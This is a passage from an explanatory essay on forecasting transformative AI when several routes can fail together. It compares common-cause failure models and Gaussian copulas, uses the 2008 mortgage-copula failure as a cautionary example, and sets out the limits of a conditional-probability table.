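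When there are many routes, a single number for the dependence between pairs also doesn't determine how many are likely to fail together. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of simultaneous failure in networks with up to 30 components, giving every pair of components the same dependence. With a pairwise beta factor of 20%, the average number of components that failed together at the first breakdown in the largest networks ranged from 1.2 to 6, depending on the model.

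A Gaussian copula is more flexible. In its simplest form it gives each route a score:

score = √ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × the route's own luck

Both kinds of luck follow bell curves. A route succeeds if its score passes a threshold, which the forecaster sets to match the route's marginal probability. The correlation ρ controls how much luck the routes share. With the three marginal probabilities above, the total is about 54% when ρ is 0.1 and 47% when ρ is about 0.4.

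The copula is convenient for a forecaster who has many routes and little idea what connects them. But it doesn't specify what causes the shared luck, so after a stall it would give the same figure for a chip shortage and a hard problem, whereas the table gives 16% and 35%.

### Mortgages before 2008

Banks used this kind of copula to price securities backed by large pools of mortgages. They divided each pool into slices, called tranches, and paid the safest tranche first. Investors in that tranche would lose money only if many homeowners defaulted together, so its value depended on the correlation between defaults. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) attributes the model's appeal to a formula that computers could solve quickly.

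Salmon recounts in *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) that the mathematician David X. Li had worked out how to estimate the correlation between defaults from the prices of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower defaulting. These prices were misleading because the swaps had existed for less than ten years, during which house prices soared and defaults were only weakly correlated. When house prices fell across the United States, homeowners in many places got into trouble at once, and the correlation rose steeply. Banks and other institutions wrote off hundreds of billions of dollars.

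Many specialists had seen the danger. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) cites critical work from 2006, including the London conference "Life after Copulas". *WARNING* (2010) suggests that managers ignored such warnings because past correlations were low and the business was profitable, and that critics may have blamed Li's formula too much. Bankers also knew that their models were very sensitive to house prices. A former ratings-agency employee told Salmon that if the agencies had allowed for falling prices, they would not have rated any of these securities.

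The copula can include the missing condition. When Hillebrand, Sengupta and Xu (2019) linked its shared factor to changes in house prices, their simulations produced clusters of defaults. The mistake before 2008 was treating the correlation as constant when it depended on something that could change.

Recent AI progress is a similarly favourable sample, because supplies of chips and money have kept growing. A forecaster who measured how often AI methods fell short together in recent years would learn very little about a world without enough chips or money. The table helps by requiring two rows for that world, but she could still give them too little probability because she has never seen it.

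### What the procedure cannot do

The table's inputs, including the 50% for tractability, are the forecaster's own estimates. Two careful people who agree on every other number could reasonably choose 30% and 70% instead, which would give them forecasts of 36% and 58%. Even engineers struggle to estimate dependence. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), they generally have a lot of information about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together. Forecasters lack both kinds of record for routes to TAI.

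The procedure also can't identify a condition that nobody listed. Suppose some event has a 10% chance of happening and would stop all three routes, but the forecaster didn't consider it when she filled in the table. Her 47% should then be 42%. If she imagines a route failing in the most favourable row, she may realise that a condition is missing, but she won't learn what it is. She can still reserve some probability for a condition she can't name.
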